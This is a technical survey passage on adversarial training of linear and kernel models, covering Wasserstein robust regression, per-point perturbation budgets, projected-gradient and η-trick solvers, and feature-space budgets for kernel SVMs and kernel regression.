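Shared and per-point budgets are two ends of one family. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ averages the $p$-th powers of the distances moved and then takes the $p$-th root. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, show that for linear regression with squared error, a radius of $\rho$ in this distance is equivalent to giving each point a budget $t_i$ of its own, subject to

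$$\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_i t_i^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p}\le\rho$$

| Order $p$ | Limit on the budgets | Result for squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average at most $\rho$ | Unlimited loss |
| 2 | Root mean square at most $\rho$ | Square-root lasso |
| $\infty$ | Each at most $\rho$ | Per-point adversarial training |

With squared error, the worst-case loss is unbounded at $p=1$ because the opponent can use the whole budget on a small share of the data. Moving a share $\gamma$ of the points by $\rho/\gamma$ uses exactly the budget, and the average loss then grows like $\rho^2/\gamma$, which has no limit as $\gamma$ shrinks. The hinge loss grows only in proportion to the distance, so the SVM's worst-case loss is finite at $p=1$. At $p=2$, the opponent does the most damage to the squared error by giving each point a budget proportional to its prediction error. If the attack's norm is $\ell_\infty$, the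 result is the square-root lasso, which minimizes the root mean squared error plus $\rho\|w\|_1$.

### Per-point budgets in linear regression

Regression predicts a number $y_i$ instead of a label. If $r_i=y_i-w\cdot x_i$ is the prediction error on point $i$, the closed form for a per-point budget of $\varepsilon$ gives the worst-case average loss

$$\frac1n\sum_i\bigl(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\bigr)^2=\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+2\varepsilon\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|\Bigr)\|w\|_*+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$$

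Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the middle term is the penalty of the lasso, which adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the mean squared error and sets many weights to exactly zero. But here $\lambda$ is $2\varepsilon$ times the average absolute error, so it shrinks as the model fits better.

Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared adversarial training with the lasso and ridge regression on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each. As the budget grew, the weights under $\ell_\infty$ attacks followed nearly the same paths as the lasso weights. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks resembled ridge regression, which penalizes $\|w\|_2^2$, until all the weights dropped to zero at a radius of about 0.3 instead of shrinking gradually as ridge weights do. Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) proved that the $\ell_\infty$ solution is also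 a lasso solution if the features have mean zero, the outcomes are positive and the weights are small enough.

The methods differ more when there are more features than training points. Many weight vectors then fit the data perfectly. Adversarial training gives exactly the one with the smallest norm for every radius up to a positive threshold, while lasso and ridge regression only approach it as their penalties go to zero.

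A single training point with $x=1$ and $y=1$ shows why. Adversarial training minimizes $(|1-w|+\varepsilon|w|)^2$. For $\varepsilon<1$, moving $w$ from 1 toward 0 increases the error $|1-w|$ by more than it reduces the attack term $\varepsilon|w|$, so the best weight is exactly 1. For $\varepsilon>1$, the best weight is 0. The lasso minimizes $(1-w)^2+\lambda|w|$, and for $\lambda$ below 2 its solution is $1-\lambda/2$, which fits the point exactly only at $\lambda=0$. The squared error is flat near a perfect fit, so even a tiny penalty moves the weight away from 1.

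Ribeiro and colleagues computed the threshold for simulated data with 60 points and found that it rose with the number of features. They also found that training with the same radius as the attack did not always give the best results under that attack, which is a reason to validate the budget even when the attacker's limit is known.

### A default radius that does not depend on the noise

The usual theory for the lasso needs a $\lambda$ proportional to the size of the noise in the outcomes, which is seldom known. For $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues bound the prediction error whenever

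$$\varepsilon>\frac{3\,\|\sum_i e_i x_i\|_\infty}{\sum_i|e_i|}$$

where $e_i$ is the noise in outcome $i$. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required radius stays the same. With Gaussian noise and $d$ features of absolute value at most $M$, a radius proportional to $M\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$ is large enough with high probability.

To get a concrete value, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the unknown noise with random numbers. On genetic data from wheat, the resulting model predicted about as well as a lasso whose $\lambda$ was chosen by a full cross-validation search. The constants in the theory are much more conservative. With 1,000 points, 100 features between −1 and 1 and a 96% guarantee, the formula of Stefansson and colleagues gives a radius of about 0.34, a third of the largest possible feature value.

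With a radius of this kind, the bound on the average squared prediction error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, or like $1/n$ if few of the true weights are nonzero and the features are not too strongly correlated. Stefansson and colleagues credit the $1/n$ rate for per-point budgets to Xie and Huo (2024). They extend both rates to every order from 2 to $\infty$, with the same default radius, and simulations with orders 2, 3, 6 and $\infty$ matched the predicted rates. How the budget is divided therefore seems to matter little for accuracy on unaltered data, although upper bounds can't rule out larger differences in particular cases.

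This default shrinks as the training set grows, by a factor of about ten when there is a hundred times as much data. A spammer can change just as many words no matter how much mail the filter has seen, so the default does not defend against an attacker.

### What carries over to classification

In regression, $w=0$ is the best solution under a per-point budget exactly when $\varepsilon\ge\|\sum_i y_ix_i\|/\sum_i|y_i|$. For an SVM with two classes of equal size, the slope of the worst-case loss at $w=0$ gives the same condition with labels of $\pm1$. The right-hand side is then half the distance between the class means in the attack's norm. A shared budget of $n\varepsilon$ has the same threshold for $\varepsilon$, provided that the norm penalty can replace the shared budget on separable data.

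The minimum-norm result has a counterpart for the norm penalty but not for per-point budgets. On separable data, minimizing the sum of the hinge losses plus $c\|w\|_*$ gives exactly the smallest-norm classifier with all margins at least 1, for every $c$ up to a positive threshold. In the example with points at $\pm2$, the threshold is 4, and any smaller positive $c$ gives $w=0.5$. As noted earlier, the smallest-norm classifier tolerates the largest per-point budget, and training under a smaller per-point budget usually gives a different classifier.

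The default radius has no such counterpart for classification yet. Its proof depends on noise that adds to a numerical outcome, whereas noise in a class label flips the label. In 2023, Ribeiro and colleagues left the extension to classification for future work, and in September 2026 Stefansson and colleagues still listed other loss functions as an open direction.

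## Algorithms that solve the training problem at scale

Zhou and colleagues trained AD-SVM with CVX, a general-purpose package that converts convex problems into a standard form and solves them. CVX gives accurate answers but takes too long on large problems, partly because the AD-SVM programs include auxiliary variables for every training point. As shown earlier, a closed form for the opponent's move leaves only one slack variable per point.

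General-purpose solvers can still be slow after this reduction, because they don't exploit the structure of the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues report that CVXPY, a similar package for Python, turns adversarially trained linear regression into a quadratic program with $2(n+d)$ variables. For the wheat data, with 504 lines and 55,067 genetic features, that is about 111,000 variables.

### Gradient descent on perturbed data

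A simpler method comes from deep learning. At each step, the learner computes the worst perturbation of every training point for the current weights, then takes a gradient step on the perturbed points. For logistic regression under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the sign-gradient attack gives the worst perturbation exactly. Charles and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to show that the learner may treat the perturbations as fixed when it computes the gradient. The method is therefore ordinary gradient descent on the closed-form objective.

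That objective contains $\|w\|_1$, which has a kink wherever a weight is zero, and $\ell_\infty$ training often makes the best value of a weight exactly zero. Suppose a feature has the value 0.1 at a positive training point and $\varepsilon=0.3$. If its weight is slightly positive, the opponent lowers the feature to −0.2, and the next step pushes the weight down. If the weight is slightly negative, the opponent raises the feature to 0.4, and the next step pushes the weight up by twice as much. The weight keeps jumping across zero unless the steps shrink. The standard guarantee for convex functions with kinks is that the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$ after $k$ steps, so making the gap ten times smaller can take a hundred times as many steps.

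*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* gives an example in which this jumping keeps the loss high. The data set is a single training point whose first feature is 2 and whose other features are all tiny, well below the budget. Each tiny feature's weight oscillates around zero. The oscillations are small, but with enough such features their combined effect outweighs the progress on the first weight. For any large enough number of steps, there is a data set of this kind on which the loss ends above a fixed constant, whatever constant step size the learner picks. If training continues, the loss rises again infinitely often, whereas in ordinary logistic regression on separable data it eventually falls at every step.

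The example is extreme, since it needs 1.6 billion features to make 100 steps fail. On any fixed data set that is separable under attack, the loss falls roughly as $1/k$, but the constant depends on the data, and no single bound holds for all data sets.

### Moving the norm into a constraint

In 2025, Ribeiro and colleagues removed the kinks from the loss by adding one variable, $t$, that stands in for the norm. If $h$ is the loss as a function of the margin, the training problem becomes

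$$\min_{w,t}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h\bigl(y_i\,w\cdot x_i-\rho t\bigr)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \rho t\ge\varepsilon\|w\|_*$$

Here $\rho$ is a positive constant that sets the scale of $t$. The formula omits the offset, but a constant feature that the opponent can't change could supply it. A larger $t$ lowers every margin, so the minimization makes $t$ as small as the constraint allows. At the solution $\rho t$ equals $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, and the problem is the same as before. If $h$ is smooth, the loss is now a smooth function of $w$ and $t$, and only the constraint has kinks.

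Projected gradient descent then repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ and $t$.
2. Move against the gradient to a trial pair $(\tilde w,\tilde t)$. This always lowers $t$, so the trial pair often violates the constraint.
3. If it does, replace it with the nearest pair that satisfies the constraint.

The third step, the projection, is cheap for both common attacks. For $\ell_2$ attacks, it multiplies all the weights by the same factor:

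$$t=\varepsilon\,\frac{\rho\|\tilde w\|_2+\varepsilon\tilde t}{\rho^2+\varepsilon^2},\qquad w=\frac{\rho t}{\varepsilon\|\tilde w\|_2}\,\tilde w$$

(If this $t$ would be negative, the nearest pair is $w=0$, $t=0$.) For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the projection moves every weight towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero:

$$w_j=\mathrm{sign}(\tilde w_j)\max(0,\ |\tilde w_j|-\varepsilon\lambda),\qquad t=\tilde t+\rho\lambda$$

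The number $\lambda$ is the one that makes the constraint hold with equality, so it solves

$$\sum_j\max(0,\ |\tilde w_j|-\varepsilon\lambda)=\frac{\rho}{\varepsilon}\bigl(\tilde t+\rho\lambda\bigr)$$

The left side never rises with $\lambda$ and the right side always does, so there is one solution, and sorting the absolute weights is enough to find it. (The main text of the paper omits the factor $\rho/\varepsilon$, but the derivation in its appendix includes it.)

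For the trial pair $\tilde w=(3,-0.1)$ and $\tilde t=1$, with $\rho=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the constraint under an $\ell_\infty$ attack requires $t\ge 0.5\times3.1=1.55$, so the pair violates it. The equation gives $\lambda=0.4$, which reduces each absolute weight by 0.2, stopping at zero. The projected weights are $(2.8,\,0)$ with $t=1.4$. The small weight is now exactly zero, whereas the sign-gradient method would have kept overshooting zero. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, the projection shrinks both weights by about 7%, to $(2.80,\,-0.093)$.

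### Convergence rates and stochastic variants

A smooth loss allows either a fixed step size or a line search, which starts with a large step and halves it until the loss falls by about the amount estimated from the gradient. For the logistic loss, a safe fixed step size is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$, if $\rho^2$ is at most that eigenvalue. The table compares the guarantees that Ribeiro and colleagues list for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The stochastic methods use one randomly chosen training point per step.

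| Method | Work per step | Gap to the lowest loss after $k$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-gradient descent | $nd$ | $1/\sqrt k$ |
| Projected gradient descent | $nd+d\log d$ | $1/k$ |
| Accelerated projected descent | $nd+d\log d$ | $1/k^2$ |
| Stochastic sign-gradient descent | $d$ | $1/\sqrt k$ |
| Stochastic projected descent | $d+d\log d$ | $1/\sqrt k$ |
| SAGA with projection | $d+d\log d$ | $1/k$ |

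The accelerated version adds momentum by moving a little further in the direction of the previous step before each gradient step. To make the gap a hundred times smaller, it needs about ten times as many steps, while plain projected descent needs a hundred times as many and the sign-gradient method ten thousand times as many.

The gradient from a single training point is a noisy estimate of the full gradient, so stochastic descent with a fixed step size never fully converges. SAGA stores the most recent gradient of every training point and uses them to cancel most of the noise. On MNIST with $\varepsilon=0.01$, its gap appeared to shrink by a constant factor with each pass through the data, which is faster than guaranteed. But a stochastic method has to project after every point, while a full-gradient method projects only once per pass. In the published code, this made the stochastic methods'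 time per pass grow quickly with the size of the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues still recommend SAGA when there are many training points, and accelerated descent otherwise.

The speed gains are clearer than the accuracy gains. On six classification data sets, adversarial training ranked the test points about as well as logistic regression with a standard $\ell_2$ penalty. It was significantly better only when predicting a yes-or-no trait of the wheat lines. Neither method was tuned; logistic regression used its default penalty, and adversarial training used the default radius from regression theory, most of which doesn't apply to classification. The comparison used unperturbed test data, so it doesn't measure robustness.

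### The plain hinge loss

The method requires a smooth $h$, such as the logistic loss or the squared hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-\text{margin})^2$. The plain hinge loss doesn't work because it has a kink at a margin of 1 that the new variable can't remove.

Squaring the hinge loss is an easy solution, but it gives large worst-case losses more weight. For the toy spam email at its lowest score of −4, the loss rises from 5 to 25.

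A learner that keeps the plain hinge can solve a quadratic program with slack variables, accept the $1/\sqrt k$ rate, or use a specialized method. Li, Chen and So (2020) developed two such methods for distributionally robust SVMs in *Fast Epigraphical Projection-based Incremental Algorithms for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Support Vector Machine*. The methods' updates include a projection onto an epigraph, the set of points on or above the graph of a function. The constraint $\rho t\ge\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ also defines an epigraph. They prove convergence rates without smoothness by showing that the objective rises at least as fast as a known power of the distance from the solution. These SVMs have the norm outside the loss, so the algorithms would need some adaptation for per-point budgets.

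With a squared hinge, AD-SVM's budgets suit projected gradient descent even better than norm balls do. In the compact program with $w=p-q$, the damage to each point is linear in $p$ and $q$, so the loss is smooth. The projection only sets negative entries of $p$ and $q$ to zero.

### The regression solver

The extra variable doesn't help as much in regression, where the worst-case loss $(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*)^2$ has another kink at a prediction error $r_i$ of zero. For this case, Ribeiro and colleagues use an identity known as the η-trick. For positive numbers $a_0,\dots,a_d$,

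$$\Bigl(\sum_j a_j\Bigr)^2=\min_{\eta}\ \sum_j\frac{a_j^2}{\eta_j}\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \eta_j>0,\quad\sum_j\eta_j=1$$

and the best $\eta_j$ is $a_j$'s share of the total. For example, $(3+1)^2=16$. With shares of 3/4 and 1/4, the right-hand side is $12+4=16$, while equal shares give $18+2=20$.

For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, $a_0$ is the absolute prediction error and the other $a_j$ are $\varepsilon|w_j|$. For fixed shares, the objective is a sum of squares in $w$, so minimizing it is ridge regression with a separate weight on each point and each feature, which has a closed-form solution. The algorithm alternates between solving this ridge regression and updating the shares. The errors and the $w_j$ often reach zero, so the code adds a tiny constant to each square to avoid dividing by zero.

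Ridge regression can be solved with a matrix whose size is either the number of features or the number of points. On the wheat data, the solver can therefore use a matrix of size 504 instead of 55,067. It finished in under five minutes, while CVXPY had not finished after a day. The advantage was smaller in another comparison with 30,000 parameters, where the new solver took 42 seconds, CVXPY's default solver took 165 and the commercial solver MOSEK took 100.

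When both the number of points and the number of features are large, Ribeiro and colleagues solve each ridge regression only approximately, since the next update will change it anyway. In one test, this version came within $10^{-10}$ of the lowest loss after 100 iterations, while plain gradient descent on the closed form was $10^{-6}$ away after 10,000.

Later work has reused the solver. Stefansson and colleagues compared an η-trick solver with one that searches for the saddle point of the min-max problem. The worst-case losses differed by at most about $10^{-6}$. The η-trick was several orders of magnitude faster for Wasserstein orders 2 and $\infty$, but only slightly faster for orders 3 and 6, where the worst-case loss has no closed form. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses the same algorithm as a subroutine in a method that summarizes data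 with combinations that each use only a few features.

### Which classifier gradient descent reaches

The SVM's penalty on $\|w\|_2$ makes the best $w$ unique, so any solver that converges finds the same weights. Logistic regression without a penalty has no minimum on data that remains separable under attack, so the direction of the weights depends on the algorithm.

Let $\gamma$ be the largest margin of the data set in the attack's norm. The data remain separable under attack when the budget is below $\gamma$. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) show in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that for budgets above $\gamma$, adversarial training has a single finite solution, which is also the solution of ordinary training with a suitable penalty on the dual norm of the weights.

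For $\ell_2$ attacks with a budget below $\gamma$, Charles and colleagues asked how long it takes to find a boundary at least $\varepsilon$ away from every point. The first of the three approaches they compared adds each round's perturbed points to the training set, then fits any linear classifier that separates everything collected so far. In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features, because each round rules out only classifiers similar to the previous one, and a high-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are far apart.

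The second approach, gradient descent on unaltered data, eventually finds the boundary with the largest $\ell_2$ distance, but it can also take exponentially long. One of their examples has a single positive point at $(1,0)$ and starting weights of $(0,c)$. The second feature is zero, so ordinary training never changes the second weight, and the first weight grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. With $c=5$ and a step size of 1, the boundary takes about 30,000 steps to reach a distance of 0.9 from the point.

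The third approach, gradient descent on perturbed data, reaches the same goal in seven steps with $\varepsilon=0.9$. The opponent exploits the useless second weight, so training reduces it right away. In general, the number of steps grows only polynomially in $1/(\gamma-\varepsilon)$. The proof first shows that the worst-case loss after $k$ steps falls about as fast as $(\ln k)^2/k$. The $\ell_2$ norm is smooth except at $w=0$, and the weights stay away from that point after the first step. Once the average loss is below $(\ln 2)/n$, no point can have a negative robust margin, since one such point would push the average above that level.

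Charles and colleagues also give an exact count for a simpler loss, $\max(0,-\text{margin})$, which is the hinge loss without the 1. If no input is longer than 1, training on perturbed points with a step size of 1 makes at most

$$\Bigl(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\gamma-\varepsilon}\Bigr)^2$$

corrections before every point is at least $\varepsilon$ from the boundary. With $\gamma=0.5$, that is 196 corrections for $\varepsilon=0.4$ and 841 for $\varepsilon=0.45$. Asking for nearly the largest possible distance is therefore expensive. In experiments on two species from the Iris flower data, gradient descent quickly reached the distance it was trained for, and progress slowed after that.

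Li and colleagues found that under $\ell_2$ attacks, adversarial training approaches the same weight direction as ordinary training, but its error can shrink at a rate of about $1/\sqrt k$ after $k$ steps instead of $1/\log k$. Halving the error then takes four times as many steps, whereas at the slower rate it requires squaring the number of steps. The faster rate requires a budget just below $\gamma$, with a gap that depends on the planned number of steps, so a user would have to know $\gamma$ in advance.

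For other norms, the limit is the direction with the largest robust margin per unit of $\|w\|_2$, and the known rates are slow. Li and colleagues also needed step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the number of features. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* removes this restriction for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and proves that the error shrinks like $\ln\ln k/\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of steps. It also gives a two-point data set on which gradient descent converges no faster. This formula gives an error of about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.15 after a billion.

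### When the optimizer doesn't match the attack

Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the limit of gradient descent is a compromise between a small $\|w\|_1$, which the attack favors, and a small $\|w\|_2$, which gradient descent favors. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, traced the bias toward a small $\|w\|_2$ to the way gradient descent measures its steps. They analyzed steepest descent, a family of methods that take the most effective step of a given length. The family includes gradient descent, which measures length in the $\ell_2$ norm, and coordinate descent, which uses the $\ell_1$ norm and changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step. Assuming an exponential loss and infinitely small steps, they proved that steepest descent in the $\ell_r$ norm approaches the classifier with the smallest $\|w\|_r$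 among those with robust margins of at least 1.

Coordinate descent therefore approaches the classifier that tolerates the largest $\ell_\infty$ budget, whatever $\varepsilon$ is used in training. For the earlier pair of points at $(2,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$, its weights approach the direction $(1,0)$ even with no attack in training, while gradient descent reaches that direction only when $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.

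The mismatch can worsen generalization under attack when data is scarce. Tsilivis and colleagues trained both methods on synthetic data that a linear classifier could separate under attack. When all features mattered and none were zero, the two methods generalized about equally well in ordinary training. In adversarial training with few points, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack was more than 20 percentage points smaller for coordinate descent. This advantage disappeared as $\varepsilon$ approached the largest separable budget, where all the methods have the same limit. It was also absent when the true classifier used most of the features but each input had only a few nonzero ones, as emails typically do.

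The parameterization also affects which linear classifier gradient descent finds. If each weight is written as a difference of two squares, $w_j=a_j^2-b_j^2$, and gradient descent adjusts $a$ and $b$, training tends towards a small $\|w\|_1$. In the simulations this worked about as well as coordinate descent, although the theory guarantees only a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the norm.

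An SVM's penalty on $\|w\|_2$ creates the same mismatch. On data that is separable under attack, an SVM with a large $C$ learns the same classifier as gradient descent. The penalty that matches $\ell_\infty$ attacks is $\|w\|_1$, and using it with the plain hinge loss would make the training problem a linear program.

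## Adversarial training of kernel SVMs

In some datasets, no linear classifier can separate the classes. Suppose legitimate points have values near 0 on a single feature $x$, while malicious points have values near −2 or 2. No threshold on $x$ separates the classes, but the sign of $x^2-2$ does. Because $x^2-2$ is linear in the features $x$ and $x^2$, an SVM that receives both can learn it.

A kernel SVM generalizes this trick. It maps every input $x$ to a feature vector $\phi(x)$, often with infinitely many entries, and fits a linear classifier to the feature vectors. It never has to compute them, because training and prediction use only their inner products, which a formula called the kernel gives directly: $k(x,x')=\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\gamma\|x-x'\|_2^2)$. It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster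 for larger $\gamma$. The score is then a weighted sum of similarities to the training points:

$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)+b=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)+b$$

However, the opponent changes $x$, not $\phi(x)$. In the example, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the score of the point at 2 by $4\delta+\delta^2$ and that of the point at −2 by $-4\delta+\delta^2$. The harmful direction depends on the point, whereas a linear classifier has one worst perturbation for a whole class. With a Gaussian kernel, the score is a sum of positive and negative bumps centered on the training points. The opponent must search this surface for its lowest point within the budget, and the search can get stuck in a local minimum, as it can with a neural network.

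The training problem is still convex in $w$, but computing the objective even once requires solving a hard problem for every training point. Ordinary kernel training always has a solution of the form above, with one coefficient per training point. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* that this guarantee fails when the opponent perturbs inputs, because the loss then depends on scores at points outside the training set.

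### A budget in feature space

The common remedy is to let the opponent replace $\phi(x)$ with $\phi(x)+d$ for any $d$ of length at most $\varepsilon_\phi$, whether or not some input has that feature vector. The classifier is linear in the feature vector, so the closed form for $\ell_2$ budgets returns, and the worst-case hinge loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1-y(w\cdot\phi(x)+b)+\varepsilon_\phi\|w\|_2\bigr)$$

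The feature-space objective is an upper bound on the input-space objective if every permitted input perturbation $\delta$ moves the feature vector by at most $\varepsilon_\phi$, because $\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)$ is then one of the permitted choices of $d$. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) proves this for squared error, and the same argument covers the hinge loss. The new objective also depends only on $\|w\|_2$ and the scores of the training points, so one coefficient per training point is again enough.

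For the Gaussian kernel, the definition shows which input perturbations a feature budget covers. Since $k(x,x)=1$,

$$\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2^2=2-2\exp(-\gamma\|\delta\|_2^2)$$

This is at most $\varepsilon_\phi^2$ exactly when

$$\|\delta\|_2^2\le\frac1\gamma\log\frac{2}{2-\varepsilon_\phi^2}$$

for budgets below $\sqrt2$. With $\gamma=1$, a feature budget of 0.1 covers input perturbations up to a length of 0.071.

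Ribeiro and colleagues give a larger region, with $\varepsilon_\phi$ in the denominator where this derivation gives $\varepsilon_\phi^2$. Their main text defines the distance between feature vectors as a norm, but their appendix expands it as a squared norm and still compares it with the unsquared budget. Their derivation for the polynomial kernel does square the budget. With $\gamma=1$ and a feature budget of 0.01, the printed formula gives a covered length of 0.071 instead of 0.007, which overstates the guarantee tenfold. The entries for the exponential and Laplacian kernels need the same correction. Because these kernels decay with the unsquared distance, their error at the same budget is a hundredfold.

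Wu and colleagues convert in the other direction, from an input budget to a feature budget, using a theorem from Xu and colleagues. For a Gaussian kernel, an input budget of $\varepsilon$ gives a feature budget of $\sqrt{2-2\exp(-\gamma\varepsilon^2)}$, which agrees with the corrected formula.

### How loose the bound can be

Yadav and colleagues describe the feature-space bound as "often over-conservative". How much it overstates the drop in score depends on where a point lies. Suppose a classifier's score is a single Gaussian bump with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\|w\|_2=1$. An input budget of 0.1 then requires a feature budget of almost exactly 0.1, so the closed form subtracts 0.1 from every margin. For a positive point at the top of the bump, the score can fall by at most 0.005, a twentieth of that. This drop equals $\varepsilon_\phi^2/2$, so the bound there becomes relatively looser as the budget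 shrinks. At a distance of 1 from the center, where the bump is steepest, the score can fall by 0.060, and the bound is only about 65% too high.

Large budgets cause a different problem. The Gaussian kernel is always positive, so two feature vectors are always less than $\sqrt2$ apart, however distant the inputs. An opponent with a feature budget of half that, about 0.71, can move any two points to their midpoint, so no classifier can get both right if they belong to different classes. This feature budget corresponds to an input budget of $\sqrt{\log(4/3)/\gamma}$. In input space, however, two distant points can stay separable until the budget reaches half the distance between them.

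Attacks on images can reach this limit with small changes to each pixel. Changing each of 784 pixels by $\varepsilon$ gives a perturbation of length $28\varepsilon$, which the feature budget has to cover. Yadav and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel with $\gamma=1/8$ for adversarial training with ten classes. For this kernel, the limit is about 14/255 per pixel. At 16/255, the feature budget would have to be 0.80, and training with that budget could not succeed on any data set.

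### adv-SVM

In 2021, Wu and colleagues built adv-SVM on this bound. They presented it as extending adversarial training from linear to kernel SVMs, and cited AD-SVM as the only earlier work on the linear case. But adv-SVM lets points of both classes move anywhere within a Euclidean ball, whereas AD-SVM uses feature ranges to limit movement and lets the opponent move points of only one class.

Their main concern was scale. A standard kernel SVM needs the similarity of every pair of training points, and their largest data set, with 200,000 images, has about 20 billion pairs. Doubly stochastic gradients avoid computing all of these by randomly drawing one training point and one random feature at each step. A random feature is a function $\sqrt2\cos(\omega\cdot x+u)$ with a random frequency vector $\omega$ and a random shift $u$. If $\omega$ comes from the right distribution, the product of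 this function's values at $x$ and $x'$ equals $k(x,x')$ on average, so a single product can be used as an estimate of the kernel.

Each step adds the new random feature to the classifier and rescales the coefficients of the earlier ones. The program stores only the random seeds and regenerates the features when needed. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the score shrinks like $1/t$ after $t$ steps if the step size decreases, and nearly as fast if it is constant.

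However, the derivation contains a sign error. It subtracts $\varepsilon_\phi\|w\|_2$ from the hinge loss instead of adding it, because its solution to the opponent's problem moves each feature vector in the direction that raises its margin. The error carries over into the gradient and the published pseudocode, where the budget makes old coefficients shrink more slowly instead of faster. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, they tested an SVM with weaker regularization, not one trained against an opponent.

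That makes the results hard to interpret, although they look good. The tests used the two image tasks and four attacks from the comparison with AD-SVM. On photographs of cars and trucks, adv-SVM with a constant step size raised accuracy under the sign-gradient attack to 74.0%, from 65.1% for the undefended kernel SVM. Under projected gradient descent, accuracy rose only from 63.3% to 66.0%. Because the defense helps much more against one gradient step than against ten, it may be misdirecting the first step without moving the boundary far from the data.

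On the digits 0 and 4, adv-SVM improved accuracy most against the attack that searches for the smallest change, from 89.4% to 95.0%. Without an attack, it lost at most half a percentage point on either task, and it trained about as fast as the undefended version. Both versions used 1,024 random features. Yadav and colleagues later found that classifiers built from random Gaussian features are less robust when they have few features, so a full kernel machine might have been a stronger baseline.

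### Kernel regression with an iterative ridge solver

Ribeiro and colleagues apply a feature budget to regression, where the worst-case squared error is $(|r_i|+\varepsilon_\phi\|w\|_2)^2$ for a prediction error of $r_i$. They solve the problem with the η-trick, as in linear regression, except that each round now solves a kernel ridge regression with a penalty of $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$. Working out the shares gives the $\lambda$ that the next round will use:

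$$\lambda=\varepsilon_\phi\,\frac{\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|}{\|w\|_2}+\varepsilon_\phi^2$$

As in linear regression, the user doesn't have to know the noise level $\sigma$. In theory, the ridge penalty should be proportional to $\sigma/R$, where $R$ is the norm of the true function, and the average error divided by $\|w\|_2$ in the first term estimates this ratio during training. With a feature budget proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, Ribeiro and colleagues bound the average squared prediction error by a multiple of $\sigma R/\sqrt n$. Their bound for ridge regression with a penalty chosen without knowing $\sigma/R$ is proportional to $(\sigma^2+R^2)/\sqrt n$, which is never smaller and grows with the square of the noise level.

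On several standard data sets, the method with its default budget predicted about as well as or better than ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty. Each round takes $O(n^3)$ time, so without further approximations the method suits much smaller data sets than adv-SVM does.

They also measured robustness on the Abalone data set. The table gives $R^2$ on test data, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the mean and negative for anything worse. In both attacks, the perturbation has a norm of up to 0.1.

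| Training | No attack | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Default feature budget | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature budget 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature budget 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input budget, $\ell_2$ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input budget, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Surprisingly, training directly against input perturbations barely improved on ridge regression, while training with perturbation budgets in feature space helped a lot. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature-space problem is easier to optimize. The input-perturbation baseline may also have been trained with too small a budget. Their table lists this budget as 0.1, but their text gives 0.05, which would be only half the attack's budget.

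The upper bound explains little of the robustness in the table. With a Gaussian kernel and $\gamma=1$, a feature-space budget of 0.01 covers input perturbations only up to 0.007, far smaller than the attacks. The robustness is therefore an empirical result, probably due in large part to the smaller weights that the budget encourages.

Ribeiro and colleagues also allow several kernels at once and give the opponent the full budget $\varepsilon_\phi$ in each feature space. The damage is $\varepsilon_\phi$ times the sum of the norms, one for each kernel. They leave classification for future work, although the closed form for the hinge loss is available.

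### Penalizing the gradient of the score

Yadav and colleagues return to perturbations of the input and replace the score near each training point with a linear approximation. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the score can then change by $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1$, as if the gradient were the weight vector of a linear classifier. To get the change in the loss, one also has to multiply by the slope of the loss, which makes the problem non-convex. For the logistic loss this slope is never steeper than 1, and putting 1 in its place gives a convex problem for two classes:

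$$\min_f\ \sum_i\log\bigl(1+e^{-y_if(x_i)}\bigr)+\varepsilon\sum_i\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1+\frac\lambda2\|f\|^2$$

Here $\|f\|$ is the length of the weight vector in feature space. For a linear classifier, the gradient is $w$ at every point, so the middle term becomes $n\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, a norm penalty outside the loss like the one that arises from a shared budget.

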